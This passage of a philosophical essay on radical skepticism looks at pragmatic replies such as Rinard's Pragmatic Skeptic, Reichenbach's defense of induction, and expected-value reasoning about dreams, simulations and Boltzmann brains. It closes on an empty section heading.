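The small differences do not show that opinion has changed. Among 2020 respondents from departments like those in the earlier survey, support is 83.2 percent for realism and 4.3 percent for skepticism. The figures are also not an argument against skepticism, since philosophers could all be making the same mistake.

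Philosophers agree much less about what is wrong with the skeptic's argument. The 2020 survey also asked which response to skepticism about the external world is strongest. Of the roughly 930 philosophers who answered, who could choose more than one response, 22.8 percent chose a pragmatic response, 22.1 percent inference to the best explanation, 18.9 percent externalism about justification, 13.4 percent dogmatism, and 10.7 percent contextualism. Another 8.4 percent chose semantic externalism, according to which the word "hand", as used by a brain in a vat, would refer to something in its computer, so most of the brain's beliefs would be true. More than half of the philosophers who answered a separate question favored contextualism about knowledge claims. Many apparently think that contextualists are right about the word "know" but that another reply to the skeptic is better.

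Rinard made a similar observation two years before the second survey. She wrote that almost everyone agrees the premises of skeptical arguments are highly plausible, but no way of avoiding the conclusion has won wide acceptance, and each of the main ones faces powerful objections. She thinks philosophers should therefore take seriously the possibility that we lack good evidence for our ordinary beliefs, and argues that we would still have practical reasons to keep them.

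## Is the need to act a reason to believe?

Rinard's proposal depends on the claim, which many philosophers reject, that the benefits of having a belief can be a reason to have it. Hume predicted that people would starve if they consistently accepted skeptical arguments. If he was right, we might conclude that the skeptic is mistaken, or only that living by the skeptic's conclusion would be a disaster. A seriously ill patient may have good reason to wish the doctor were wrong, such as children to raise, but this doesn't change what the scan shows.

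Wright argued that we are entitled to trust some things without evidence. In 2005, Duncan Pritchard objected that this argument showed only that rejecting skepticism is the practical choice, "but we knew that already". In Pritchard's view, the need to avoid paralysis is a reason to proceed *as if* our beliefs were true, but not to think that they are. Hannon quotes the passage in *Skepticism: Impractical, Therefore Implausible* and agrees that, in general, an inconvenient theory can be true.

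Hannon makes an exception for skepticism about knowledge. Following Edward Craig, he thinks people have the concept of knowledge mainly because they need to pick out reliable informants. Suppose a student and an expert birdwatcher are looking at a goldfinch. Neither can rule out being a brain in a vat, but the birdwatcher can tell a goldfinch from a woodpecker and the student can't. To find out what the bird is, you need a word for what the birdwatcher has and the student lacks. A concept of knowledge that nobody satisfied would be useless for this, so Hannon concludes that it is not our concept.

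What people use a concept for is evidence of what the concept is, so this argument is not wishful thinking. If someone defined "sharp" so strictly that no knife was sharp, we could fairly object that cooks need to tell their knives apart. But Hannon's argument assumes that the birdwatcher is more reliable than the student. A skeptic who says we have no evidence for this, or for anything else about the world, is doing more than setting too high a standard for knowledge, and against that skeptic Pritchard's complaint still applies.

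Pritchard later decided that it was "too quick" to call Wright's argument merely practical. In *Wittgenstein and the groundlessness of our believing* (2012), he allows that avoiding paralysis might be a purely intellectual aim, since a paralyzed mind can't find anything out. But he is still puzzled by how you could have a reason to believe a claim that was not also a reason to think it true, since to believe something is to believe that it is true.

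### The right and the wrong kind of reason

Many philosophers express this puzzle by distinguishing right and wrong kinds of reason. For belief, the right kind is evidence, and the wrong kind is some advantage of having the belief. Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, illustrate the distinction with a demon who threatens to torture you unless you admire him. You would be much better off admiring him, but his threat does not make him admirable. Similarly, Pascal argued in his wager that we should believe in God because the expected benefit is infinite, but that benefit is not evidence that God exists.

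Gertken and Kiesewetter take three typical marks of the difference from Mark Schroeder. If someone offered you a thousand dollars to believe that it is snowing in Lima, you would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to do so. If you managed it, people who judge beliefs by the evidence would still call yours irrational. The offer also has no bearing on whether your belief would be correct, because that depends on the weather in Lima.

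Some philosophers conclude that an offer of money for believing that it is snowing is only a reason to *want* to believe it, or to bring the belief about, for instance by visiting a hypnotist. On this view, the need to get downstairs is a reason to want to believe that the stairs will hold, but not a reason to believe it.

However, that matters less for the stairs than for Pascal's wager. An atheist persuaded by Pascal has to acquire a belief, but you already believe that the stairs will hold and only have to leave that belief alone. Even someone who thinks that all reasons for belief are evidence can agree that you have a good practical reason not to spend time trying to unsettle it. The skeptic can agree too, since this is a reason for acting and doesn't show that the belief is justified.

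### Clifford's shipowner and James's conditions

The best-known dispute about practical reasons for belief began in 1877, when the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects his ship is unsound. Repairs would be expensive, so the owner stifles his doubts until he sincerely believes the ship is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the passengers' deaths, and added that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. If the radical skeptic is right that our evidence for even ordinary beliefs is insufficient, then by this principle the passengers were also wrong to believe that the sea exists.

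William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that we may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence, but only under strict conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) explains. The evidence must leave the matter open. The alternatives must be "live", meaning that the person could really believe either. The choice must also be momentous and forced, so that refusing to choose has the same effect as choosing one of the alternatives. A cancer patient might meet these conditions if he has read that people who firmly expect to survive are more likely to do so. He lacks sufficient evidence that he will survive, but believing it may help make it true.

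Some interpreters think James would have defended belief in the external world in the same way, but his conditions do not fit it well. Hardly anyone considers being a brain in a vat a live possibility, and James still required evidence where the alternatives are not live. He also said he was leaving "systematic philosophical scepticism" out of account. McCormick (2020), in *Value Beyond Truth-Value*, thinks it is a mistake to extend his argument to the skeptic, because James assumed that we can attain truth.

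### Rinard's Pragmatic Skeptic

Rinard does what James avoided and grants the skeptic's claim about evidence. She imagines a "Doubting Skeptic", who argues that we lack good evidence for our ordinary beliefs and urges us to give them up, much as a vegetarian urges people to give up meat. Her "Pragmatic Skeptic" answers as follows:

1. We lack good evidence for our ordinary beliefs.
2. But the only reasons that should guide what we believe are practical ones, of the kind that could also be reasons for action.
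3. We are better off keeping our ordinary beliefs than suspending judgment.
4. So we should keep them.

The second step is the controversial one. Rinard defends it elsewhere, but points out that it fits well with the first. Clifford's principle appeals partly because of the picture of a mind in which every belief rests firmly on evidence. If the skeptic is right, nobody can have such a mind, and a person who tried would end up with no beliefs.

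A weaker second step might be enough. *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism* (2024) describes a moderate pragmatism on which there are both practical and evidential reasons for belief. A moderate could say that practical reasons decide when we have no evidence either way, but would still have to explain why a lack of evidence isn't itself a strong reason to suspend judgment. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip, 2025) defends a view on which practical needs shift the threshold of evidence required for belief without affecting how well justified the belief is. That would not be enough, because Kornblith's objection to contextualism applies here too. A lower threshold doesn't help if your evidence equally supports your being a handless brain.

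Rinard's Pragmatic Skeptic resembles Hume, who accepted skeptical arguments in his study and forgot them at dinner. But she keeps her beliefs even while she is thinking about the arguments, whereas Hume wrote that the skeptic seems, at least for a time, to destroy all conviction. Hume stressed that we cannot help believing, while she says we are better off believing, whether or not we can help it. Hume also said that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, which suggests he might have rejected her second step.

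Like the contextualists, she wants to explain why the same person can agree with the skeptic in class and claim to know things everywhere else. But she thinks the skeptic is right in both places, and doesn't appeal to changing standards for "know". If a stranger asks whether you know what time it is, you should say yes and tell him, because this will help him and explaining skepticism won't. She can therefore allow that people understand the word "know", but she has to say that they constantly use it to make false claims.

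Hannon objects that this amounts to keeping "two sets of books". If we talk about knowledge because it is useful, it is hard to see why the real standard for knowledge would make all this talk false. That is a good objection to a skeptic who thinks knowledge requires certainty. But Rinard can answer that she uses the ordinary standard, which requires good evidence, and that we have none.

Other critics doubt that people can choose whether to keep their beliefs, in which case it seems pointless to ask whether they should. Rinard replies that even if you can't change something about yourself, it can matter greatly whether you would have reason to change it if you could. A gay man who thinks he should become straight if he could may live with shame. He may be much happier if he comes to think there is nothing to correct. Similarly, someone convinced by the Doubting Skeptic might regard her beliefs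 as an affliction and look for a cure, while the Pragmatic Skeptic is glad to have hers.

Another objection is that no one can keep believing something while admitting a lack of evidence for it. Rinard points out that people stay sure a friend is innocent when they know the evidence is mixed, or feel confident that they will quit smoking although their record suggests otherwise. These people admit they lack good evidence, but they do have some, such as years of friendship. The Pragmatic Skeptic has to keep believing that her friend exists while holding that her evidence favors this no more than it favors a computer program. That is psychologically odder, though Rinard is right that it isn't impossible in principle.

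A harder problem is that the third step relies on ordinary beliefs. The Pragmatic Skeptic thinks she is better off believing that hemlock is poisonous because she already believes that it is. Rinard accepts this, since the Pragmatic Skeptic is deciding whether to give up her own beliefs, not trying to convert the Doubting Skeptic. Rinard adds that the arguments for distrusting reason are as plausible as those for distrusting the senses, and that nobody could argue a person out of distrusting reason. But many other sets of beliefs support themselves in the same way, including, as Rinard says, many religious and political views. She suggests that recognizing this could make us judge people who hold those views less harshly.

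### The overconfident teacher

If the Pragmatic Skeptic may keep beliefs that lack evidence because they do her good, it seems anyone may do the same. Rinard considers a teacher whose students gave her excellent evaluations last term and poor ones this term. The teacher admits that, on balance, her evidence no longer suggests she is excellent, but she still believes it. She reasons that, since she is excellent, doubting it would only make her sad and lead her to waste time on improvements she doesn't need.

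Rinard thinks the cases differ because the teacher's beliefs are in tension. The teacher thinks that evaluations are a decent guide to teaching, but she trusts one set and ignores the other without any reason to think the first was more accurate. If her belief is true, she can't explain how she got it right. The Pragmatic Skeptic believes that she has hands because she seems to see them, and she also believes that seeming to see hands is a reliable sign of having them, so she can explain how she got it right.

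Rinard concedes that the teacher, given what she believes, should not change her mind. But the rest of us suspect that she needs to improve, so we have reason to point out the tension in her beliefs, and people tend to give up beliefs when they notice such a tension. This explains why we would argue with her, but it gives us little basis for criticizing her if she removes the tension by adding another belief, for instance that a jealous colleague forged the bad evaluations. Her beliefs would then fit together, but she would still be deceiving herself.

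McCormick, who also defends practical reasons for belief, offers a better test. She distinguishes what suits one person from the interest everyone has in forming beliefs in ways that usually lead to truth. A belief's practical value can justify it only if we can keep the belief without breaking the rules that serve this interest. The teacher fails this test because she has to ignore her evaluations, and Clifford's shipowner fails it too. Belief in the external world passes because nobody has to ignore evidence to keep it. McCormick also doesn't have to concede that the skeptic is right about our evidence.

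McCormick's test, like Wright's conditions for entitlement, does not easily exclude belief in an undetectable spirit. She has in mind beliefs that make a coherent life possible, but believers in the spirit might sincerely say that they could not live coherently without that belief. The test also assumes that we can tell which rules usually lead to truth, which the radical skeptic denies.

### Reichenbach's defense of induction

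Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, tried to show, without relying on any belief that the skeptic doubts, that induction is worth using. He complained that Hume was not alarmed enough by his own argument that we cannot justify induction without assuming that nature is uniform. If nothing justified induction, Reichenbach wrote, the procedure of science would sink "to the level of a game". He accepted that we cannot show that induction will succeed, but argued that we should use it because it will succeed if any method can.

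Suppose you want to know what proportion of a certain kind of seed will sprout in the long run. Reichenbach's rule of induction tells you to take the proportion that has sprouted so far as your estimate, and to correct it as you plant more. For this purpose, nature is uniform if the proportion settles toward some fixed value, called a limit, as the number of seeds grows. You don't know whether it does, so there are two possible states of the world and two policies:

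| | Nature is uniform | Nature is not uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | You find the long-run proportion eventually | You fail, because there isn't one |
| Use another method | You may or may not find it | You fail, because there isn't one |

The top-left entry follows from the definition of a limit. If the proportion settles toward 0.8, then after some point it always stays within 0.01 of 0.8, and after a later point it always stays within 0.001. Your estimate is the observed proportion, so it does the same.

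Even if the proportion never settled, induction could still help you if a clairvoyant predicted each seed correctly, because her success would itself be a regularity. By keeping a record of her predictions, you could learn through induction that she was reliable, and then consult her.

In both columns, induction does at least as well as the other method, and it does better if nature is uniform and the other method fails. Decision theorists call this dominance. The argument is attractive mainly because you can use it without knowing how likely nature is to be uniform. Reichenbach compared the situation to that of a doctor who can't say whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could.

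The argument gives you a reason to *use* induction if you want to find long-run proportions, but no reason to believe that nature is uniform or that your estimate is close to the truth. Reichenbach called such estimates "posits", and according to Pincock (2021), in *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism*, he thought that a broadly empiricist theory of knowledge should rest on decisions of this kind. Bertrand Russell thought that this was not enough for someone who believes that science describes a real world, who must claim to know some principles that experience does not establish. Russell criticized Reichenbach's argument in a 1948 book, and Reichenbach defended it in a letter to him the following year. Shaffer uses that letter to trace their disagreement to different assumptions about metaphysics.

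The argument has a gap, because it supports some rival inductive rules just as well as Reichenbach's. Suppose you have planted 100 seeds and 80 have sprouted. If *m* out of *n* seeds have sprouted, Reichenbach's rule gives the estimate *m*/*n*, which here is 80 percent. Under one rival rule, you pretend that you also planted 900 seeds that did not sprout, so the estimate is *m*/(*n* + 900), or 8 percent. This looks absurd, but the imaginary seeds matter less as you plant more real ones. If 8,000 out of 10,000 sprout, the rival estimate is about 73 percent, and if 800,000 out of a million do, it is 79.9 percent. Whenever there is a limit, both estimates approach it, so the rival rule also succeeds in the first column, and it does no worse in the second.

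You could get almost any estimate from your 100 real seeds by changing the number of imaginary seeds and how many of them sprouted, and your rule would still pass Reichenbach's test. Reichenbach knew about such rival rules and preferred his own as the simplest. Its simplicity makes it easier to use, but doesn't show that it will bring you close to the truth any sooner.

This matters because people act after a limited number of observations. A gardener with 100 results has to decide how many seeds to buy this spring. Even if her estimates are guaranteed to become accurate eventually, they could be badly wrong for the rest of her life. The problem is worse with the staircase, because you want to get down safely today. If nature is about to stop being uniform, the stairs might give way and you might float gently down from the window. The table leaves this out because it covers only success in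 finding long-run proportions. For a single descent, taking the stairs does not dominate jumping. You need some reason to think that the stairs are safer, and Hume argued that you have none.

### Acceptance and belief

Reichenbach's posits are closer to what some philosophers call acceptance than to belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers define acceptance in very different ways, but they usually mean a voluntary attitude that a person takes in order to reason and act. A defense lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case, even if she thinks he did it. She could not decide in the same way to *believe* it. If acceptance is enough for action, a person could accept that the stairs will hold because she needs to get down, and suspend judgment about whether they will.

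This would remove Pritchard's puzzle, because nobody finds it strange to accept something for practical reasons. Wright describes our attitude to our most basic commitments as a kind of rational trust, partly because he allows that evidence governs belief in the strict sense. But Pritchard points out that accepting a claim commits you only to acting as if it were true, and that you cannot know something you don't believe. So someone who only accepts that she is not a brain in a vat does not know it, which leaves the skeptic's premise about the vat unchallenged.

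A person might gladly give up belief if she could live on acceptance, treating claims as working assumptions. She could still eat, keep appointments and take the stairs, but Rinard thinks she would lose a great deal. Being genuinely uncertain whether her partner and friends exist would be deeply depressing. She would also have less reason to help someone who seems to be in pain if she had no opinion about whether anyone was there. Robert Nozick thought he could not know that his children were not automata, since all his evidence would be the same if they were. But he believed they were not, and said he would stake his life on it. Few parents could feel that way about something they had adopted only as a working assumption.

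Robert Pasnau, who also suspects we have no good evidence for anything, recommends an attitude between the two, which he calls hope. A hopeful person believes that her children are real and doesn't fear that she is wrong, but has no particular degree of confidence that she is right. Rinard finds this hard to understand because she thinks confidence is part of believing.

Other people would also notice if someone accepted things without believing them. In *The Ethics of Scepticism*, Navarro (2026) argues that radical skeptics can offer others only "careful beliefs", which are either estimates or reports of how things appear. If you ask a skeptical friend whether the ice on the lake is thick enough to walk on, you want an answer you can rely on and hold her to, not a report that it appears thick enough from where she is standing. Yet she relies every day on people who do commit themselves to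 an answer, such as the inspector who certified her elevator. Navarro calls this free riding. He does not offer this charge as a refutation of the skeptic's arguments, and it applies less clearly to Rinard's character, who has full beliefs and is willing to share them.

It is also doubtful whether acceptance could replace belief everywhere. The lawyer who accepts her client's innocence still believes many other things, including that she has a client, that the trial is on Monday, and that arguing for his innocence may get him acquitted. She also stops accepting his innocence when she goes home and advises her sister not to hire him. A person who merely accepted everything would have no such background beliefs and would never set her assumptions aside. She would rely on the floor always and for every purpose, and would be as astonished as Hume if it gave way. She would then have most of what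 people ordinarily mean by believing that the floor is there, even if she insisted that she only accepted it.

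## How should someone act who thinks the skeptic might be right?

Someone who takes the skeptic's arguments seriously could become a little less sure of her beliefs without giving them up or turning them into working assumptions. She would still think there is a road in front of her, but would allow some chance that she is dreaming it.

Her decisions should depend on her credence that she is actually in a skeptical scenario. This is different from her opinion of the skeptic's thesis, which is about justification. Schwitzgebel argues in *Credence-First Skepticism* (2022) that skepticism becomes relevant to how people behave once we treat it as a matter of credence instead of knowledge.

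### Expected value

Expected value is a way of comparing acts when you are unsure how they will turn out. You give each possible outcome of an act a number for how good it is, multiply that number by your credence in the outcome, and add up the results. Suppose a raffle ticket costs 1 dollar and you have a credence of 0.1 that it will win 20 dollars. Buying it has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 1, or 1 dollar. You will probably lose, but if money is all you care about, buying the ticket is the better choice.

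Let *s* be a person's credence that she is in some skeptical scenario, so that her credence in the ordinary world is 1 − *s*. She is choosing between two acts, A and B, and her choice does not affect which kind of world she is in. Write O(A) for the value of A in the ordinary world and S(A) for its average value in the scenarios, and likewise for B. Then:

EV(A) = (1 − *s*) O(A) + *s* S(A)

EV(B) = (1 − *s*) O(B) + *s* S(B)

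Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

EV(A) − EV(B) = (1 − *s*) [O(A) − O(B)] + *s* [S(A) − S(B)]

If her choice makes no difference in the scenarios, the last term is zero. The remaining term is the difference in the ordinary world multiplied by a number that is positive as long as *s* is below 1. So the act that is better in the ordinary world is better overall, however strongly she suspects that she is dreaming.

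Suppose someone who thinks the skeptic might be right is about to cross a road. Looking first takes time worth 1 unit of value to her. If she doesn't look, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a car will hit her, which would be a loss of a million units. In the ordinary world, looking is better on average by 1,000 − 1, or 999 units. If she is 99 percent sure that she is in a skeptical scenario where nothing she does matters, looking is still better by 0.01 × 999, or 9.99 units. If the delay would annoy her in the scenario too, looking is better by about 9 units, and she would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of the scenario before it made sense not to look.

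Looking before you cross the road would also help in many skeptical scenarios. A brain in a vat connected to a faithful simulation of traffic would feel the pain of being hit. Hanson (2001) argues more generally in *How To Live In A Simulation* that the chance of being in a simulation should influence your decisions only to the extent that your acts have different consequences there.

The same calculation favors taking the stairs over jumping from the window, which Reichenbach's argument could not do. Suppose you have some credence that nature will stay uniform, and you expect jumping to turn out no better than taking the stairs if it doesn't. Then the stairs have the higher expected value. Unlike Reichenbach's, this argument needs a credence in uniformity, and it doesn't justify that credence, though any credence above zero is enough.

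### Reasons for a small doubt

Some choices do make a difference even in skeptical scenarios. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) puts his credence in all radically skeptical scenarios combined at 0.1 to 1 percent, give or take a factor of ten, and argues that this much doubt should occasionally change what a person does.

Schwitzgebel takes a scenario seriously only if there is some positive reason to think it might be real. For dreams, the reason is that researchers disagree about what they are like, and some think they can be just like waking life. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that dreams are sketchy, like daydreams, and that printed words don't stay put in them, so his detailed experience of his office suggests that he is awake. But he gives a 20 percent chance that he is wrong about dreams in general and, if he is, a 20 percent chance that he commonly dreams of ordinary days in the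 office, which makes a 4 percent chance of both. Even then, most of his office experiences would occur while he was awake, and he has doubts about the reasoning itself, so he puts the chance that he is dreaming now at roughly 0.1 percent.

Schwitzgebel's second reason is that we might be living in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that advanced civilizations might run huge numbers of simulations containing conscious people like us, and he put the chance that we are in one at about one in three. David Chalmers holds that a large and lasting simulation would not be a skeptical scenario, because it would still contain cups and houses, though they would be made of computation. Schwitzgebel therefore counts only simulations small or brief enough to make many ordinary beliefs false, such as one that contains a single room and started five minutes ago.

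Some argue that if we are simulated, we are more likely to be in a large simulation because large simulations contain more people. If there were a million simulations of one person each and a single simulated planet of a billion people, a simulated person would be a thousand times more likely to live on the planet. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, replies that simulating a planet might take so many resources that hardly anyone does it. People today run many small simulations, but almost none with billions of individually modeled inhabitants.

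He also gives some credence to strange possibilities in cosmology and to scenarios he has overlooked. But he sees no reason to think there is even a one in a million chance that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. The scenario that philosophers discuss most therefore hardly affects his decisions.

Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, thinks even 0.1 percent is far too high a credence in radical skepticism. All our evidence is compatible with everything turning into plum jam tomorrow, but a rational person gives that possibility negligible credence. He thinks scenarios in which our experiences deceive us deserve the same treatment, and he admits that this begs the question against people who believe they are simulated. Schwitzgebel could accept that Schwarz may be right about rationality without being 99.999 percent sure that he is. Schwarz could answer that being unsure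 about a theory of rationality is not evidence that anyone is dreaming. If he is right, *s* should be so small that only enormous stakes could make it matter.

Looking more carefully will not always settle whether you are in a skeptical scenario. By Bayes's rule, your new odds of being in one are your old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is in that scenario, divided by how likely it is in the ordinary world. Imagine 1,000 people who all see a cup, one of whom is having a perfect dream. If you are one of them, seeing the cup rules nobody out, so the odds that you are the dreamer are still 1 to 999. Now suppose the dream is an ordinary one, and printed words stay still in only one such dream out of ten. If you read a steady page, the odds fall to 1 to 9,990. So evidence can count against ordinary dreams, though not against perfect ones or the brain-in-a-vat scenario.

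### The leap and the garden

One day, when Schwitzgebel was revising his section on dreams, he walked across an empty campus to the library. On the way, he spread his arms, looked at the sky and leapt, in case he could fly. He estimated afterward that his credence that he was dreaming had been about 0.3 percent, higher than usual because he had been reading about people who dream that they have woken up. He thought that if he was dreaming, he had an even chance of flying. The numbers below are his and are relative to an ordinary walk to the library.

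| | Dreaming (0.3%) | Awake (99.7%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | +100 if he flies, −1.05 if he doesn't | −0.1 | about +0.05 |
| Keep walking | −1 | 0 | −0.003 |

In a dream, the leap is worth 49.475 on average, halfway between 100 and −1.05. The leap's overall expected value is therefore 0.003 × 49.475 − 0.997 × 0.1, or about 0.049. Walking to the library is wasted effort in a dream, so its expected value is 0.003 × (−1), or −0.003, which means the leap was the better choice.

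With these values, leaping is better only if his credence that he is dreaming is above about 0.2 percent. Had his credence been its more usual 0.1 percent, he should have kept walking. A dreamer would fail half the time and a waking person every time, so the failed leap should have lowered his credence from 0.3 to about 0.15 percent, which is too low to justify a second try. An onlooker would also have made walking the better choice, because leaping would have been more embarrassing.

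In his other example, Schwitzgebel could spend a quiet Sunday in the garden weeding, which was unpleasant but would benefit him later, or reading a book by Jorge Luis Borges. In the ordinary world, he valued the two equally. Reading was worth 2 now and 1 later, and weeding −1 now and 4 later. In a skeptical scenario, he thought there was only a 50% chance that there would be a later.

| | Skeptical scenario (1%) | Ordinary world (99%) | Expected value |
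|---|---|---|---|
| Read Borges | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2.995 |
| Weed | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 4 = 3 | 2.980 |

He read Borges. Someone suggested that he had already decided to and was looking for an excuse, and he admitted that this might be so.

The doubt could affect his choice only because the two options were tied. If weeding had been better by 0.02 in the ordinary world, he should have weeded. In general, someone with a 1 percent credence in skeptical scenarios should switch to another option only if it is better in those scenarios by more than 99 times as much as it is worse in the ordinary world. The chance of flying in a dream can meet that condition, because a leap on an empty path does almost no harm if she is awake. For someone 99 percent sure that she is in a skeptical scenario, anything more than one ninety-ninth as much would be enough. She would still look before crossing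 the road but would hardly ever weed.

Hanson likewise advises people who might be in a simulation to "live more for today", since it might stop at any moment. He imagines a simulated party planned to last one night, whose guests have no reason to save for retirement. This possibility is a reason to favor the present, but a weak one on Schwitzgebel's numbers. A 1 percent credence in the scenarios and an even chance of no future in them reduce the expected value of all later benefits by half a percent. A reduction that small would make hardly any pension plan a bad idea.

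A skeptical scenario can also be frightening without affecting what anyone should do. On a plane descending through fog, Schwitzgebel put his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million. He put the chance that he was in a short-lived simulation at one in a thousand, so by his own estimates the simulation was the greater danger. But he could do nothing about it, so it didn't change how he acted.

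### Boltzmann brains

Some modern cosmology seems to provide a scientific reason for doubt. Particles moving at random will, very rarely, form something orderly. If the universe lasts long enough, they will sometimes form a brain with exactly your present experiences and apparent memories. Such a brain will fall apart almost at once. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our part of the universe might be a chance fluctuation. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) explains that the leading cosmological model arguably implies a universe that lasts long enough for Boltzmann brains to vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Nearly all observers with your exact experiences would then be Boltzmann brains.

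You cannot rule out being a Boltzmann brain by waiting a few seconds to see whether you survive, because nearly all observers who seem to remember having just waited would be Boltzmann brains with false memories.

Carroll thinks we should reject such a model anyway, because it is "cognitively unstable". What you had learned about physics would lead you to believe that you were probably a Boltzmann brain. But if you were one, that knowledge would have formed in your head by chance, and you would have no reason to trust it. You could not believe the model and also believe that you had good reason to. He therefore recommends giving such models a credence of zero, or very close to it, before looking at any evidence.

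Schwitzgebel agrees that it is probably unstable to be more than 50 percent confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, but he denies that evidence against its own source cancels itself out. Suppose everything you know about the outside world comes from video feeds, and one day they show you that the feeds are unreliable. It would be absurd to throw out this evidence because it came from a feed and go back to trusting the feeds completely. You should trust them less, even if you cannot tell what is wrong with them. A small credence spread over several skeptical scenarios is stable, while near certainty about one of them may not be.

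A case in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga 2025) supports this reply. You swallow a pill that you take to be aspirin, and then read the label. It describes a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you trust the label, you should conclude that you can't trust it, but Elga shows that there is no paradox. If you were sure beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see such a label, you should conclude that you took it. If you thought that a misprint, bad eyesight or some other drug could also explain what you saw, you should be confident that something is wrong but unsure what. Either way, you don't have to assume that you can read labels reliably. You only have to compare how likely you were to see those words under each explanation.

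The same comparison may count against Boltzmann brains. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) argues that most of them would have jumbled experiences, since there are far more ways for an experience to be jumbled than orderly. Suppose one in a billion has an orderly experience like yours. Your experience would then be about a billion times less likely in a universe where nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains than in one without them, so it is strong evidence against the first kind of universe.

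Carroll rejects this argument's assumption that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. By the same reasoning, your being human would be strong evidence that Jupiter's atmosphere does not contain a trillion intelligent creatures, because if it did, you would probably be one of them. It seems wrong that you could learn this without looking at Jupiter.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, avoid the problem by asking only whether *you* are a Boltzmann brain, not whether Boltzmann brains exist. If the odds that you are one start at 1 to 100, your evidence would have to be 100 times more likely for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer to make the odds even. But coherent experience is less likely for a Boltzmann brain, so the odds go down. On this view, you could accept that the universe contains countless copies of your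 brain and remain confident that you are not one of them. They openly assume that you were entitled to low odds at the start, so their argument deals with the new evidence from physics but doesn't answer the radical skeptic.

The dispute about Boltzmann brains continues, but very little in daily life depends on it. A Boltzmann brain would not last long enough to finish reading a sentence, so its choices would make almost no difference. Even someone who thinks they are fairly likely to be one would therefore make nearly all the same decisions.

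### Remote scenarios with enormous stakes

A tiny credence can still matter if the stakes are large enough. Schwitzgebel considers giving a credence of one in 10³⁰ to the possibility that a god will forever torture anyone who tries to fly. If the torture had a value of −10⁴⁰, it would lower the expected value of trying to fly by 10¹⁰, making the 0.05 he hoped to gain irrelevant. Someone could invent a similar threat against walking, weeding or any other act.

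His first answer is that nothing supports the existence of this god, whereas research on sleep gives some support to the dream. That is a good reason to give the god a very low credence, but a large enough threat can outweigh any credence above zero, however low. He adds that there might equally be a god who *rewards* people for trying to fly. If the two gods are equally likely and the reward is as good as the torture is bad, they cancel out, and he can return to the ordinary calculation.

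But the cancellation has to be almost perfect. If the cruel god were just 1 percent more likely than the generous one, leaping would still lose 10⁸ units. If the torture and the reward were infinite, they would not cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. And many people would not find the two gods equally likely. Someone brought up to believe that God punishes pride might expect him to punish an attempt to fly. Schwitzgebel calls the cancellation only "a reasonable simplifying assumption", which seems fair.

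Assuming that opposing possibilities cancel out is most reasonable when nothing favors one direction over the other. Brief simulations do not cancel out, because all of them make later benefits less certain. Hanson advises being entertaining so that whoever runs the simulation keeps you in it, but it is unclear whether the possibilities cancel out here. People who simulate history for amusement might prefer dramatic characters, but historians might prefer typical ones.

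You could also limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing is worse than −1,000,000, an outcome with a credence of one in 10³⁰ can never outweigh the pleasure of a leap. But near the limit, you would have to treat a great deal of additional suffering as hardly any worse. Or you could ignore all credences below some threshold, such as one in a billion. Then you might ignore a serious risk because you had divided it into many small ones. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is made up of 10 million ways for it to happen, each with a chance of one in 10 billion, you would ignore every one of them. Anyone who uses expected value faces these difficulties outside skepticism too, such as when a stranger promises limitless wealth in return for a wallet.

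### The skeptic without credences

A Pyrrhonian who suspends judgment about everything has no value of *s* to put into the calculation. Suspending judgment differs from having a credence of 0.5, because someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the road is real has a definite opinion. That opinion gives her an excellent reason to look both ways.

She can get some guidance without estimating *s*. If looking is better in the ordinary world and makes no difference in the scenarios, it is better whenever *s* is below 1, so that is all she has to grant. But a Pyrrhonian doesn't grant even that, and she also suspends judgment about whether cars injure people, so she can't say that looking is better in the ordinary world. Since the calculation doesn't rank any act above another for her, she has to choose in some other way, by following appearances, as Sextus recommended, or persuasive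 impressions, as Carneades recommended.

Some philosophers would reply that someone who claims to suspend judgment has credences whether she admits it or not. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the bets she would accept. If credences are just dispositions to act this way, we can infer them from what people do. On this view, a woman who always looks before she crosses the road has a high enough credence that cars are dangerous to make her look, and her claim to suspend judgment about whether they are dangerous is false.

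On this view, it is hard to have no credences, but it is also hard to detect credences in skeptical scenarios. If a choice makes no difference in those scenarios, someone whose credence in them is 0.99 will choose exactly as someone whose credence is zero. So when a person looks both ways before crossing a road, we can infer what she thinks cars would do if the road were real, but not how sure she is that it is real.

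Bets don't help much either in measuring how likely someone thinks it is that he is dreaming. Schwitzgebel says he would not risk his whole retirement fund to win a dollar by betting that he is awake, "if that were somehow possible". But he could lose that bet only in a dream, where there would be no fund to lose. If he cares only about real money, he should accept the bet however likely he thinks it is that he is dreaming. A choice like the leap is a better test because it offers something worth having even in a dream. If he values flying as much as he says but keeps walking on an empty path, he probably puts the chance that he is dreaming below 0.2 percent.

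## What is wrong with using radical doubt against one claim only?

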